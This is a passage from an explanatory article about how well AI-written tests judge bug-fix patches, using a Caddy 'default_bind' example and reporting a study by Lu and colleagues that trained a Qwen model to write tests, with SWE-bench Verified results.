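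A bug-fixing task from the web server Caddy still shows the difficulty. Caddy would not start if a user listed several addresses under its `default_bind` setting. The official tests check the order of the addresses, but GPT-5.6 Sol's test did not, so it accepted a patch labeled wrong. It also required an error if the list was empty, which the official tests do not, so it rejected a patch labeled correct. The bug report mentions neither the order nor the empty list, so a maintainer could reasonably prefer either set of tests on each point.

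The tasks are also harder than average, because Lu and colleagues removed those for which a panel of test writers consistently recognized the reference fix. Generated tests may do better on ordinary bugs than they did on these tasks.

Models can learn to write better tests. Lu and colleagues trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model on records of coding agents repairing programs, then added records of agents writing tests. When they chose the test-writing records by how well the tests sorted many patches into correct and incorrect, rather than by whether the tests accepted the reference fix, the share of tasks in which the model's tests sorted every patch correctly rose from 2.26% to 3.23% with the same amount of data. Doubling the test-writing data raised the share to 3.88%, compared with 1.29% for the model trained only on repairs. The model trained on the doubled data also solved 71.8%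 of SWE-bench Verified, compared with 67.5% for the repair-only model.
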